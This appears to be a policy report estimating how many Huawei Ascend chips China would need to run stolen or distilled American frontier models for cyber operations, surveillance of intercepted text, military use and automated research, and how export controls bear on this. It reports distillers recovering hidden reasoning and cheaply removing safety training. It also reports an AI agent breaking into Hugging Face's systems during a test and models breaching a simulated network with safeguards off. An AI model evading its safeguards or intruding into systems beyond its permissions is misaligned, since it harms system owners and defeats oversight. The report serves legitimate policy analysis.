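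Future distilled models may capture less of the original model's abilities. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, although Moonshot and DeepSeek both found a way to recover the original by replaying it in a new session. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to models it considered less protected.

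### What a distilled model asks of Chinese chips

Training on copied answers takes little computing power. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total 230 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the 35 trillion that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume for K3's pre-training. A cluster of 50,000 950DTs, which would need 49 days for that pre-training, could make one pass over the copied answers in about eight hours. A cluster of 1,000 would take about 16 days.

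Generating the answers takes the most computation in making such data, and it runs on the American developer's chips. Since generation also takes most of the time in modern reinforcement learning, a developer copying the model can in effect move some of its post-training onto hardware that export controls keep out of China.

Distillation doesn't replace pre-training, because the copied answers are useful only to a model that already has broad knowledge and skill. The copier still needs a cluster like Meituan's to pre-train one, or a strong model that somebody else has released. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale itself requires advanced chips, but this argument is more convincing for pre-training the new model than for training it on the copied answers. K3 is also poor evidence that a developer can make a near-frontier copy on Chinese chips, because the US government accused Moonshot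 of using banned Nvidia chips as well as distilling Claude, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

The copier's main advantage is in serving the model, because it chose the design. It can pick a size that fits in memory. Eight of the smaller 950DTs hold 768 GB, so a model with a trillion weights in MXFP4, at about 530 GB, would leave nearly 240 GB for KV caches. The copier can also make each expert wide enough for the arithmetic to hide the network traffic, train the model from the start to work in a number format that Ascends handle well, and choose a form of attention for which Huawei already has fast kernels. DeepSeek did much of this for V4.

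### The public record on stolen weights

No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known. The OECD entry on Moonshot has "stealing" in its title but describes distillation, in which the weights never leave the American company.

In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a long study of how to protect model weights from theft. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

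The lack of reported thefts is only moderate evidence that none has happened, because a careful thief would leave few traces and a victim might keep quiet. The public often learns of security failures at AI companies only when someone involved chooses to disclose them. In July 2026, for example, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it during an internal test, according to Lawfare.

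### From a weight file to a working service

A thief with only the weight file would first have to work out the model's design. The file holds large tables of numbers, whose shapes reveal details such as the number of layers and experts. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build a model. But they may not reveal every detail, such as the exact rule the router uses to pick experts. A wrong guess might cause a silent fault like those that Yu's team and Nvidia's engineers encountered with V4, leaving a model that writes fluently but reasons badly. Using Chinese hardware makes little difference at this step, because a few chips of any make can run one slow copy for experiments.

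Ascends make the most difference to the serving code. American developers write their fast kernels for Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, and those kernels don't run on Ascends. Code for Nvidia's chips would be the most useful to a thief, since Huawei's tools can already convert some of it. Code for TPUs or Trainium would be useful mainly as a description of what the model computes. In either case, engineers would have to write new kernels for any unusual operators and deal with the crashes and missing features that Yu's team found in Huawei's software.

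Number formats such as Nvidia's NVFP4 add a smaller difficulty, because converting the weights costs either accuracy or memory.

A model built for Nvidia's racks may also be awkwardly large for Huawei's. A GB300 rack's 72 GPUs have 20.7 TB of memory in total. Matching that takes 144 of the larger 950DTs or 216 of the smaller ones, which would fill between two and four of Huawei's 64-chip cabinets. Huawei's network can join that many chips, so the model could still run, but each copy would need more of them.

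The last requirement is the software that turns a model into an agent by letting it run commands, search files, browse the web and keep notes. This software runs on ordinary processors, so the make of accelerator doesn't matter. Some of it is not secret. attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, in March 2026. A thief could also connect the model to an open-source agent program, though the model might do worse with tools it hadn't trained on.

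Earlier ports of open models to Ascends give some idea of how long the hardware-specific work takes. Huawei and SiliconFlow published their results for R1, which had not been built for Ascends, five months after DeepSeek released it. But their engineers had public code to compare against, as AMD's did during their 26 days of work on V4, and DeepSeek itself helped prepare V4 for Ascends. A state-backed team with good kernel writers might need a few months to port an undocumented model, and AI agents could shorten that. The port seems unlikely to fail altogether, because frontier models consist mostly of the same matrix multiplications, attention and expert layers that Ascends already run.

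Unlike a distilled copy, a stolen model would also keep the safety training that makes it refuse some requests. Removing that training takes little computing power. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost at a few thousand dollars for an open Zhipu model.

### How the two kinds of copy age

A stolen model has all the original's abilities, but it falls behind as American developers release newer models. StepFun, one of the six companies in the agencies' advisory, was copying Claude Opus 4.5 between late 2025 and early 2026. By September 2026 Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so someone who stole Opus 4.5 at the start of the year would have been five versions behind.

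Chinese models can also overtake a stolen one. Opus 4.8 was available by June 2026. By 22 July, Moonshot had released K3, which scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. A thief who took Opus 4.8 in June might not have finished porting it before K3 was released.

A thief would gain more from a model that the public can't use. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not generally available. But the lead gained by stealing such a model might be short. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. In this one skill, a thief who took Mythos Preview in April would have been about five months ahead of someone who waited for Zhipu's model, or about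 three months ahead if porting the stolen model took two months.

Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a theft saves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train with about 3.5 × 10²⁵ a year later. On 50,000 950DTs, that would cut the training run from about 204 days to 72. The developer would have to know the better methods, which are a separate target for spies. They are harder to protect than weights because they exist in documents, code and people's heads.

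A distilled model also becomes outdated, but a developer with continued access to newer American models can keep updating it, while a thief has to break in again to get newer weights. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, and Alibaba used Claude's answers in three successive versions of Qwen.

An operator could also combine the two methods by training stolen weights further on newer models' answers, which would take far fewer chips than pre-training. The Shenzhen team's retraining of V4-Pro shows that Ascends can do this for a model with 1.6 trillion weights. The operator would first need training kernels for the stolen model's design, which is more work than porting it for inference alone.

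## How many domestic chips intelligence and military uses would need

The number of Ascend chips a Chinese agency would need to run a stolen frontier model depends on the model's size and how much work the agency gives it. Any estimate rests on assumptions, because American developers don't publish the size of their frontier models and intelligence agencies don't publish their workloads.

### A fleet for 10,000 agents

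This estimate is for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights stored in 8 bits. It uses 185 billion of them per token, five times as many as DeepSeek-R1. That is 3.7% of the total, the same share as in Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. The hypothetical agency uses Huawei's 910C, chosen here because its serving speed is the best documented. Forty of these chips, with 128 GB of memory each, can hold one copy of the weights but have almost no room left for KV caches.

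The agency wants to run 10,000 agents at once, each writing 20 tokens per second without a break. In the R1 test by Zuo and colleagues, each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second at about that speed per user, so R1 would need

*10,000 × 20 ÷ 1,943 ≈ 103 chips*

Decode work grows roughly in proportion to the number of active weights, so the stolen model would need about 515 chips. Huawei's engineers tuned R1 by hand, and a team porting an unfamiliar model would probably do worse. At half their efficiency, the team would need about 1,030 chips, or 0.07% of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

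That figure is too low for real agents, because the R1 test used prompts of about 4,000 tokens, while the average input in DeepSeek's live service on Ascends was 98,440 tokens. R1 stores about 70 KB of keys and values per token, so an input of that length takes up 6.9 GB. Reading all of it for every new token would require about 1,380 TB per second of bandwidth for 10,000 agents. At half the bandwidth that Huawei's attention software reached in the R1 test, this would take another 1,030 chips. Sparse attention would reduce this number, while a model that stores as much per token as Llama 3 70B would need almost five times as many.

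The agents also need chips for prefill. Suppose each agent writes 500 tokens, calls a tool and gets back 2,760 new tokens, the average amount of new text per request in DeepSeek's service. The fleet must then process 1.1 million new tokens per second. The 910C processed 5,655 per second with R1. If it runs at a tenth of that rate because the model is larger and less well ported to the chip, prefill requires 1,950 more chips.

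Finally, the agency needs spare capacity for faults and busy periods. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham cut their theoretical figure for DeepSeek's Ascend chips to 45–70% of its original value for such reasons, so doubling the fleet is a reasonable allowance.

| Assumption added | Chips needed in total | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the weights | 40 | 0.003% |
| Decode at R1's measured speed | 103 | 0.007% |
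| Five times the active weights | 515 | 0.03% |
| Half the measured efficiency | 1,030 | 0.07% |
| Histories of 98,000 tokens | 2,060 | 0.14% |
| Prefill, with 97% of input cached | 4,010 | 0.27% |
| Double capacity for faults and peaks | 8,000 | 0.5% |

A fleet of 8,000 chips would fill 21 CloudMatrix384 systems, about 2% of the number Huawei says its customers have deployed, and draw about 12 megawatts.

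The number of chips needed depends far more on caching than on the model's size. Doubling the weights used per token from 185 billion to 370 billion would increase the fleet to about 14,000 chips. Without caching, the chips would have to process every agent's whole history again at each step, and the fleet would need about 143,000 chips, nearly a tenth of Huawei's output for the year.

Generating tokens faster also requires more chips. At the R1 test's faster setting of one token every 15 milliseconds (about 67 per second), 10,000 agents would need about 1,240 chips for R1 alone, 12 times as many as at 20 tokens per second.

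### Cyber operations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a rough indication of what one network attack costs. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had stronger security controls than an earlier test and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

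*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model broke into the test's target in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The $168 price allows only a guess at how many chips OpenAI used, and this one is deliberately high. It assumes that the whole $168 went on renting Nvidia B300s at $4 an hour, with no profit for OpenAI, which would buy 42 chip-hours. At Liang's ratio of four Ascends to one Nvidia chip, the same work would take 168 Ascend-hours, or 11 Ascends for the length of the attack. An agency with 11,000 Ascends could then run 1,000 such attacks at once, and nearly 570,000 attacks in a year.

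Real operations would be harder than AISI's test, in which the models' cyber safeguards were switched off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An agency would also use computing power for finding targets, failed attempts and staying hidden. But even if attacking a real network took 100 times as much computing power, 11,000 chips could still support attacks on ten networks at once.

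Model quality probably matters more than the number of chips. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the test in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so a thief with its weights might have gained little from more chips.

### Reading intercepted text

Chinese agencies don't publish how much text they intercept, so the volume here is invented. Ten messages a day from each of a billion people, at 100 tokens per message, would be a trillion tokens a day. That is close to the 1.1 trillion that OpenRouter sends to DeepSeek's three leading models each day, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham.

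Reading is almost all prefill. It gains little from caching because every message is new, but it can run around the clock, and a backlog does little harm. At the same reduced speed, the stolen model would need about 20,500 910Cs to read everything. Going by 8-bit arithmetic speed, about 30,700 950PRs could do the same. That is 4% of the 750,000 that Epoch AI expects in 2026, and they need no HBM.

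An agency would waste chips by running its best model on every message. DeepSeek's small V4.1 Flash processed 26,030 new tokens per second on each 950DT that did prefill, so about 450 of those chips could read the full trillion tokens. Prefill also produces the first token of the answer, which is enough for a verdict such as "relevant" or "not relevant". If the small model forwarded 1% of the messages to the stolen model, the stolen model would need about 200 more chips. Recordings would take more chips, because the agency would have to transcribe them first.

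In a December 2024 patent application, a state-owned Chinese defence institute proposed training a military language model on signals intelligence and other sources, according to the security firm Recorded Future (2025).

### Officials and automated researchers

A service for officials would need many more chips. Suppose 10 million officials each send 20 requests in an eight-hour working day, with 4,000 tokens of new input and 500 of output per request. The fleet would have to process 800 billion input tokens and 100 billion output tokens in those eight hours. Running the stolen model would take about 49,000 chips for prefill and 18,000 for decode, or 134,000 in total with the same spare capacity as before.

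Most of those chips would have little to do at night. They could read the trillion intercepted tokens in under four hours.

The agency would have little reason to build this service around a stolen model. Giving millions of people access would make the theft hard to hide, and Chinese developers already offer capable models that use fewer chips. If the officials' traffic is spread over eight hours, the chips would have to process it at a rate of 2.7 trillion tokens a day. That is within the capacity that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate for DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends running V4-Pro, so a fleet of that size might be enough.

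Current use also seems lighter than this. Most police applications of DeepSeek are still pilots, and officers mainly use it for basic tasks such as drafting documents, according to Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Local governments adopted DeepSeek quickly in 2025, but Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* describes a shortage of computing power and energy in many parts of the country as a bottleneck.

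Automated AI research could use almost any number of chips, since more agents can always try more ideas. At the rate worked out above, 100,000 agents would need 80,000 chips just to run. Their experiments would also need training chips, and developing a single model of K3's size could occupy about 34,000 950DTs for a year. If the agents produced ideas faster than the agency could test them, adding agents would achieve little.

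### What the armed forces have asked for

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its purchasing notices, and several groups of American researchers have studied them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has done much of this work. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 for command, surveillance and targeting systems. Another CSET study found 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations over the same two years. State-owned enterprises and defence research institutions made up 11 of the 15 most frequent winners.

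The table gives examples from two later accounts. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* is an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the procurement records in a November report by two House committees.

| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s | McFaul and Bresnick |
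| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range that works with DeepSeek and other large models | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | A DeepSeek system for translation, information extraction and flight-path analysis | McFaul and Bresnick |
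| January 2026 | Servers able to run Qwen and DeepSeek for a command system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on a network without internet access | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek for a cyber range, and DeepSeek or Qwen for medical records | IANS |

These notices are good evidence that the PLA wants to run commercial Chinese models on its own hardware, but much weaker evidence of how it uses them. A request doesn't prove that anyone delivered the system, and the House committees didn't identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick also caution that public documents don't show how widely the PLA has adopted AI. The notices presumably leave out classified purchases and most buying by civilian intelligence agencies.

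The known amounts are small. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, a quarter of what the stolen model's weights would need. On a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day, Cheung and Lau found dozens over six months in 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek. One supplier, Shanxi 100 Trust, builds its AI systems mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips and Kunpeng general-purpose processors, and has defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per 950DT, 50 million yuan would buy about 370 chips, not counting servers and networking, which is roughly the number in one CloudMatrix384. The 8,000-chip fleet would cost about 20 times as much.

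The PLA has also kept looking for Nvidia hardware. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) draws on more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traces a supply network of 374 companies. Between 2019 and 2025, PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times, and nearly half of these requests were for the A100 or A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. One cybersecurity unit wanted A100 servers to run hashcat, a password-cracking program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*.

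Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo played down these findings in The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*. He said that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more and that the PLA had requested far fewer. He took this as a sign that China's military relies at least partly on domestic chips. But 100,000 chips is a poor benchmark for running a finished model, since 10,000 could support thousands of agents.

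### Rules that favour domestic chips

Beijing encourages state bodies to buy Chinese hardware through Xinchuang ("information technology application innovation"), a programme that Cheung and Lau describe as a framework for promoting Chinese technology products and reducing reliance on foreign ones. Shanxi 100 Trust belongs to the programme and may also work on classified projects. State-owned companies seem to be following the same policy. In June 2026 China Telecom bought 40,000 servers for $1.7 billion (Liu, 2026, *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance*). The orders favoured servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors, so they are weak evidence of demand for AI accelerators.

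McFaul and Bresnick found that many PLA procurement documents require domestic technology. The requirement can't be universal, because some units were openly requesting H100s and H20s in mid-2025. Cheung told Reuters that the PLA was shifting towards domestic hardware. Reuters couldn't confirm this, but its review of notices and patents found that PLA affiliates wanted and used Huawei chips, according to Taipei Times (2025).

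Security rules may raise the number of chips needed more than a preference for Chinese brands would. An agency that keeps its model on an isolated network, as the May 2026 notice required, can't borrow idle chips from another agency. Each network needs its own copy of the weights and its own spare capacity. If 30 agencies each wanted a separate CloudMatrix384, they would need 11,520 chips, even if they rarely used them.

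### Competition with commercial demand

The table puts the hypothetical fleets side by side.

| Use | Assumed load | Chips | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted text, small model first | 1 trillion tokens a day | 650 | 0.04% |
| Cyber operations | 1,000 attacks at once | 11,000 | 0.7% |
| Intercepted text, stolen model only | 1 trillion tokens a day | 20,500 | 1.4% |
| AI research, excluding experiments | 100,000 agents | 80,000 | 5% |
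| Service for officials | 10 million users | 134,000 | 9% |

The Chinese state could probably get enough chips for cyber operations or for processing filtered text with little effect on Huawei's other customers. It could also take over 910Cs that are already installed instead of waiting for new ones to be made.

The two largest fleets would be on the scale of the biggest commercial orders. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek wants more, but Huawei can't make enough, and the order may take over a year to fill, according to Сизов's *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg story.

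One of Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek currently plans to use the new chips for running models, not training them. A state fleet for automated research would also run models, so it would compete with DeepSeek for the same chips. Beijing could have its own order filled first, but DeepSeek would then wait longer for the chips it needs to serve its customers. An official service would harm DeepSeek less if it ran on DeepSeek's models, because it would need far fewer chips and could share the company's existing fleet.

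## Whether export controls matter once weights are in hand

Most of the debate about export controls is about whether China can train its own frontier models. Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to train one until the stolen model falls behind, so the arguments about training apply only then. The few writers who consider what the controls would do after a theft mostly conclude that chips would matter even more.

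### Writers on theft

In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a podcast from around the end of 2024, Lennart Heim, an information scientist at RAND, said that training may take tens of thousands of GPUs, but the result is just a file, and anyone who gets the file needs far fewer GPUs or none. He warned that leaks of American companies' secrets undermine the controls completely. But he also said that a developer short of chips might be able to serve only 1 million users instead of 10 million. Stealing the weights would spare a developer the training, but it would still need chips to serve users.

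In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects that if very powerful AI arrives soon, American companies' security will be too weak to protect it, and China will probably steal the key early models, including some that can fully replace human experts. The two countries would then differ mainly in how many chips they have, how quickly they adapt to a stolen model and how well they use it. He thinks chips would matter most, because the AI itself could speed up the adaptation. He concludes that export controls are particularly important but must cover chips for inference as well as training.

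*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes a similar prediction. In the scenario it defends, China steals finished weights and algorithmic secrets but stays three to six months behind through 2028, mainly because AI researchers need chips for their experiments. In the group's model, giving a country 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, speeds up progress only 25-fold. This is a forecast rather than evidence, and it matters mainly for a thief who wants to automate AI research.

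In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, from mid-2026, ChinaTalk founder Jordan Schneider argued that the amount of AI a country can use is what counts in the long run, because China can steal weights and copy data and methods. He estimated China's disadvantage in computing power at 10 or 12 to one against the rest of the world.

These writers all have large-scale uses in mind, such as running an economy or a research programme, and none estimates how many chips a smaller operation would need.

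### How many copies can run

Heim has made the fullest case that the number of copies matters, though he was writing about competition in general. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he compares AI systems to "virtual employees" and argues that the United States, with roughly ten times China's computing capacity, can employ about ten times as many. (His own chart gives the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, a ratio of between six and seven.)

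After a theft, both countries have the same model, so the comparison is how many agents each country's chips can run. The hypothetical stolen model in the previous section needed about 8,000 of Huawei's 910Cs to run 10,000 agents. At that rate, all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 could run about 1.4 million agents. Nvidia's 2026 output could run 26 to 36 million, depending on whether memory bandwidth or arithmetic is the limit. The controls also affect speed, because running each agent about three times as fast can take 12 times as many chips.

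But the most dangerous uses may need few copies of a model. By the previous section's deliberately high estimate, running 1,000 network attacks at once would take 11,000 Ascends. Huawei's customers already have about 35 times that many 910Cs in supernodes. A state that gave these attacks priority would have enough chips even if Huawei never made another.

Heim's own argument supports this objection. He writes that controls have more effect on a whole ecosystem than on a single training run, because a country short of chips can still give one priority project enough of them. Running a stolen model for a spy agency would be such a project, and would need far fewer chips than training a frontier model.

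Defenders of the controls can reply that slowing Chinese training also helps protect the United States from cyberattacks. Schneider points out that a lead in model quality gives American companies time to find and fix software bugs before the Chinese state has an equally good model to exploit them, and the controls help preserve that lead. If China stole a model's weights, the lead would end for that model, and the American companies' only remaining advantage would be that they could run more copies of it. Running more copies would help them find bugs faster, but it wouldn't make other organisations install the fixes any sooner.

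### Chips taken from other work

A chip running a stolen model can't be used for other work. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim says a chip shortage could compound. A developer with fewer chips serves fewer users, so it collects less data and revenue and can afford fewer chips for its next model. He accepts that Chinese state subsidies could partly break this cycle.

Running a stolen model for a cyber unit would take little computing power from other users, but running 100,000 automated researchers would take a considerable amount. A thief could also run the model on chips that are of little value for training. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that the scattering of China's computing power has been a disadvantage in the past but matters less as AI development shifts towards inference.

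Another way around the shortage is to use chips abroad. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Schneider for the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that American clouds can run Chinese models such as Kimi K3 once their weights are public, so China's lack of chips doesn't limit their use. A thief who wanted to keep a stolen model secret would have to be more careful, because the cloud company might discover it.

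The US rule of November 2026 on remote access would restrict this route but not close it. Its threshold of about 760 H200s is designed to prevent training. Based on rated speed and bandwidth, a data centre just below that threshold could run roughly 1,200 to 1,400 of the previous section's agents, enough for a fairly large cyber operation.

### When the stolen model falls behind

Once a stolen model is out of date, the thief must steal another or train a successor. Another Epoch AI article, on how developers with little computing power keep up, argues that copying rivals' methods or training on their models' outputs mainly helps a developer catch up rather than overtake. It adds that these techniques narrow the gap only if they help the weaker developer more than the stronger one. Stealing weights meets that condition because the victim gains nothing, but it only brings the thief level with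 the stolen model.

How much export controls matter depends on how far China lags. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a 2026 podcast, Mallaby argued that a lag of three to six months is unimportant if China puts AI to use faster. His guest Chris McGuire, who worked on technology controls in the Biden White House, replied that faster adoption couldn't make up for a lag of 18 to 24 months. He added that the controls would hurt China more each year as frontier training needed more chips.

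McGuire's prediction depends on training runs continuing to grow. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025) estimates that the computing power used for frontier training has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If a frontier run took 10²⁶ operations in 2026, growth at that rate would bring a 2028 run to about 1.8 × 10²⁷. A cluster of 50,000 Huawei 950DT chips would need about 200 days for the 2026 run and almost ten years for the 2028 run.

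Jared Kaplan put an upper limit of 10²⁶ operations on most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which makes such growth less certain. If better algorithms keep training runs below that level, a thief with a large domestic cluster could train a successor to the stolen model rather than steal another. Blablová and Rahman date the first large language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips to January 2024, when iFlytek released Spark 3.5.

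Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, gives the strongest reply. It argues that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, so a developer with fewer chips will find fewer improvements. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has a commercial interest in the controls, but Heim and the AI Futures Project make the same argument. Someone who steals a model's weights could avoid some of the experiments by stealing the algorithms too.

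### Models built around Chinese chips

Epoch AI argues that export controls hold Huawei back in two ways. Restrictions on memory and lithography machines limit how many chips it can make, and SMIC's older manufacturing process limits how fast each chip can be. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham agree that the controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but think the controls may increasingly shape how Chinese models are designed rather than determine whether anyone can build them.

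The two views are compatible because they answer different questions. Epoch AI compares Huawei's total output with Nvidia's, while Tech Buzz China and Cunningham ask whether one well-supplied developer could finish one model. Total output matters for running a stolen model across an economy, and the ability to finish a model matters for replacing the stolen one or not needing to steal it.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers design their models around the limits of their hardware. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had developed a form of sparse attention to save computation and memory, and that Zhipu had adopted it. He said Moonshot had developed a different design that handles up to a million tokens while using much less computation and memory.

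A stolen model was designed for other chips, so this adaptation doesn't directly help the thief. If the model's KV cache is large or its experts are hard to divide, each agent will need more Ascends than with a Chinese model of similar ability. In this respect, the controls hinder the use of stolen models more than domestic ones.

The thief could get around this by distillation. It could use the stolen model to generate as many answers as it liked, including the full reasoning that American companies now hide, and train a new model designed for Ascends on those answers. Moonshot may have collected 230 billion tokens from Claude, though that figure is a guess. The 8,000-chip fleet could generate that much text in about two weeks. The new model would probably be somewhat less capable than the original, but would be cheaper to run.

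### Do the controls help Huawei?

Some critics think the controls strengthen Chinese chipmakers. The Washington technology think tank ITIF (2025) argues that the US government is hastening China's rise. It prefers controls on chipmaking equipment to broad bans on chip sales.

Epoch AI thinks export controls could help Huawei improve its software, because they push more Chinese work onto Ascends and Huawei can learn from developers' problems as Nvidia has. Chinese developers may also tell Huawei more about their designs than secretive American developers would tell a chipmaker. According to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to move their training code from CUDA to Huawei's software.

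This work would directly help someone who stole a model, because better kernels and serving programs would shorten the port and reduce the number of chips the model needs. The gains could be large. In the Shenzhen team's training of DeepSeek-V4, software changes alone nearly tripled utilization, which has nearly the same effect as tripling the number of chips.

But extra customers can't give Huawei more chips while it lacks memory. McGuire calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's total computing power. Anthropic adds that China launched its major chip programmes years before the controls, so it would have pursued independence anyway. That is true of the government's plans, but it doesn't explain why companies that preferred Nvidia would have spent their engineers' time on Huawei's Ascend chips without the controls.

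Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects on different grounds, estimating that China's lag in frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its controls. Schneider put the lag at about six months in mid-2026, so the size of the change is uncertain. The comparison also can't show how small the lag would have been without controls. Anthropic attributes much of the catching up to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, which would mean that the controls had gaps, not that they were bound to fail.

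Chinese companies say they need American chips. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying them "huge, really huge". It also says that those who call the controls futile are mainly officials and state media. An executive who wants to buy chips has reason to stress the shortage, and officials have reason to play it down. But Chinese companies ordered millions of H200s, which suggests that the shortage is real.

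### Which control affects which use

Most new controls would come too late to affect the use of a model already stolen. An Ascend takes eight months to make, and American developers may release several better models in that time. The number of chips available to a thief therefore depends mostly on the controls in force before the theft.

| Control | Uses of stolen weights it restrains most | Uses it barely affects | When a tighter rule takes effect |
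|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips and remote access | Services for millions of people, automated research, training a successor | Small operations on chips already in China | Within weeks or months |
| High-bandwidth memory | Large fleets of agents that write a lot of text | Reading intercepted text | Within months, or up to about two years if buyers have stockpiled |
| Chipmaking equipment | Future growth in all large-scale uses | Anything the existing chips can run | After several years for new machines, sooner for parts and servicing |

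The timings are rough estimates based on how long the chips take to make and how earlier controls worked.

Controls on finished chips act fastest, but they can't disable chips that have already arrived. They are also the only controls that force a thief to port a stolen model to other chips. A thief with plenty of Nvidia chips could run a model built for them with its existing kernels and number formats. ITIF prefers freer chip sales with strict limits on chipmaking equipment, which would therefore help a thief in the short term, even if it weakened Huawei later.

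How much export controls affect serving depends on which chips they cover. The Institute for Progress objected to the planned export of 1.3 million H20s because Nvidia had optimised them for inference. Rules based only on arithmetic speed would miss such chips. The January 2026 limits count memory bandwidth but still allow the H200.

Memory controls target serving more directly. Heim told ChinaTalk that banning sales of HBM to China probably affects the use of models more than their training. According to Epoch AI's production figures, losing all foreign HBM in 2026 would have reduced the total arithmetic speed of Huawei's output by 43%, while the total bandwidth of its chips with HBM, the ones best suited to decode, would have fallen by 64%. The 950PR would have been unaffected, and it can do most of the work of reading intercepted messages.

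These controls have been slow to take effect. According to RAND, industry leaked the plan in July 2024, five months before the announcement, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. Huawei's stockpile is due to run out in 2026, so the controls should limit decode most in 2027 and 2028, before China's own HBM production grows much larger.

How quickly that production grows depends partly on equipment controls, which have gaps. Epoch AI lists the tools used to stack chips, many of which are also used to make HBM. Controls cover the tools that fill the vertical holes with copper and the etching tools made by the American company Lam Research, but not those made by its Japanese rival Tokyo Electron. Machines for cutting, bonding and inspecting the dies are uncontrolled. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to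 45% in the last quarter, though Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal.

Lithography controls should last longer. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make AI chips in significant numbers in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces the rules strictly and extends them to key equipment and components. Any model stolen in 2026 would be obsolete long before then, but the timing affects how many copies of later models a thief could run.

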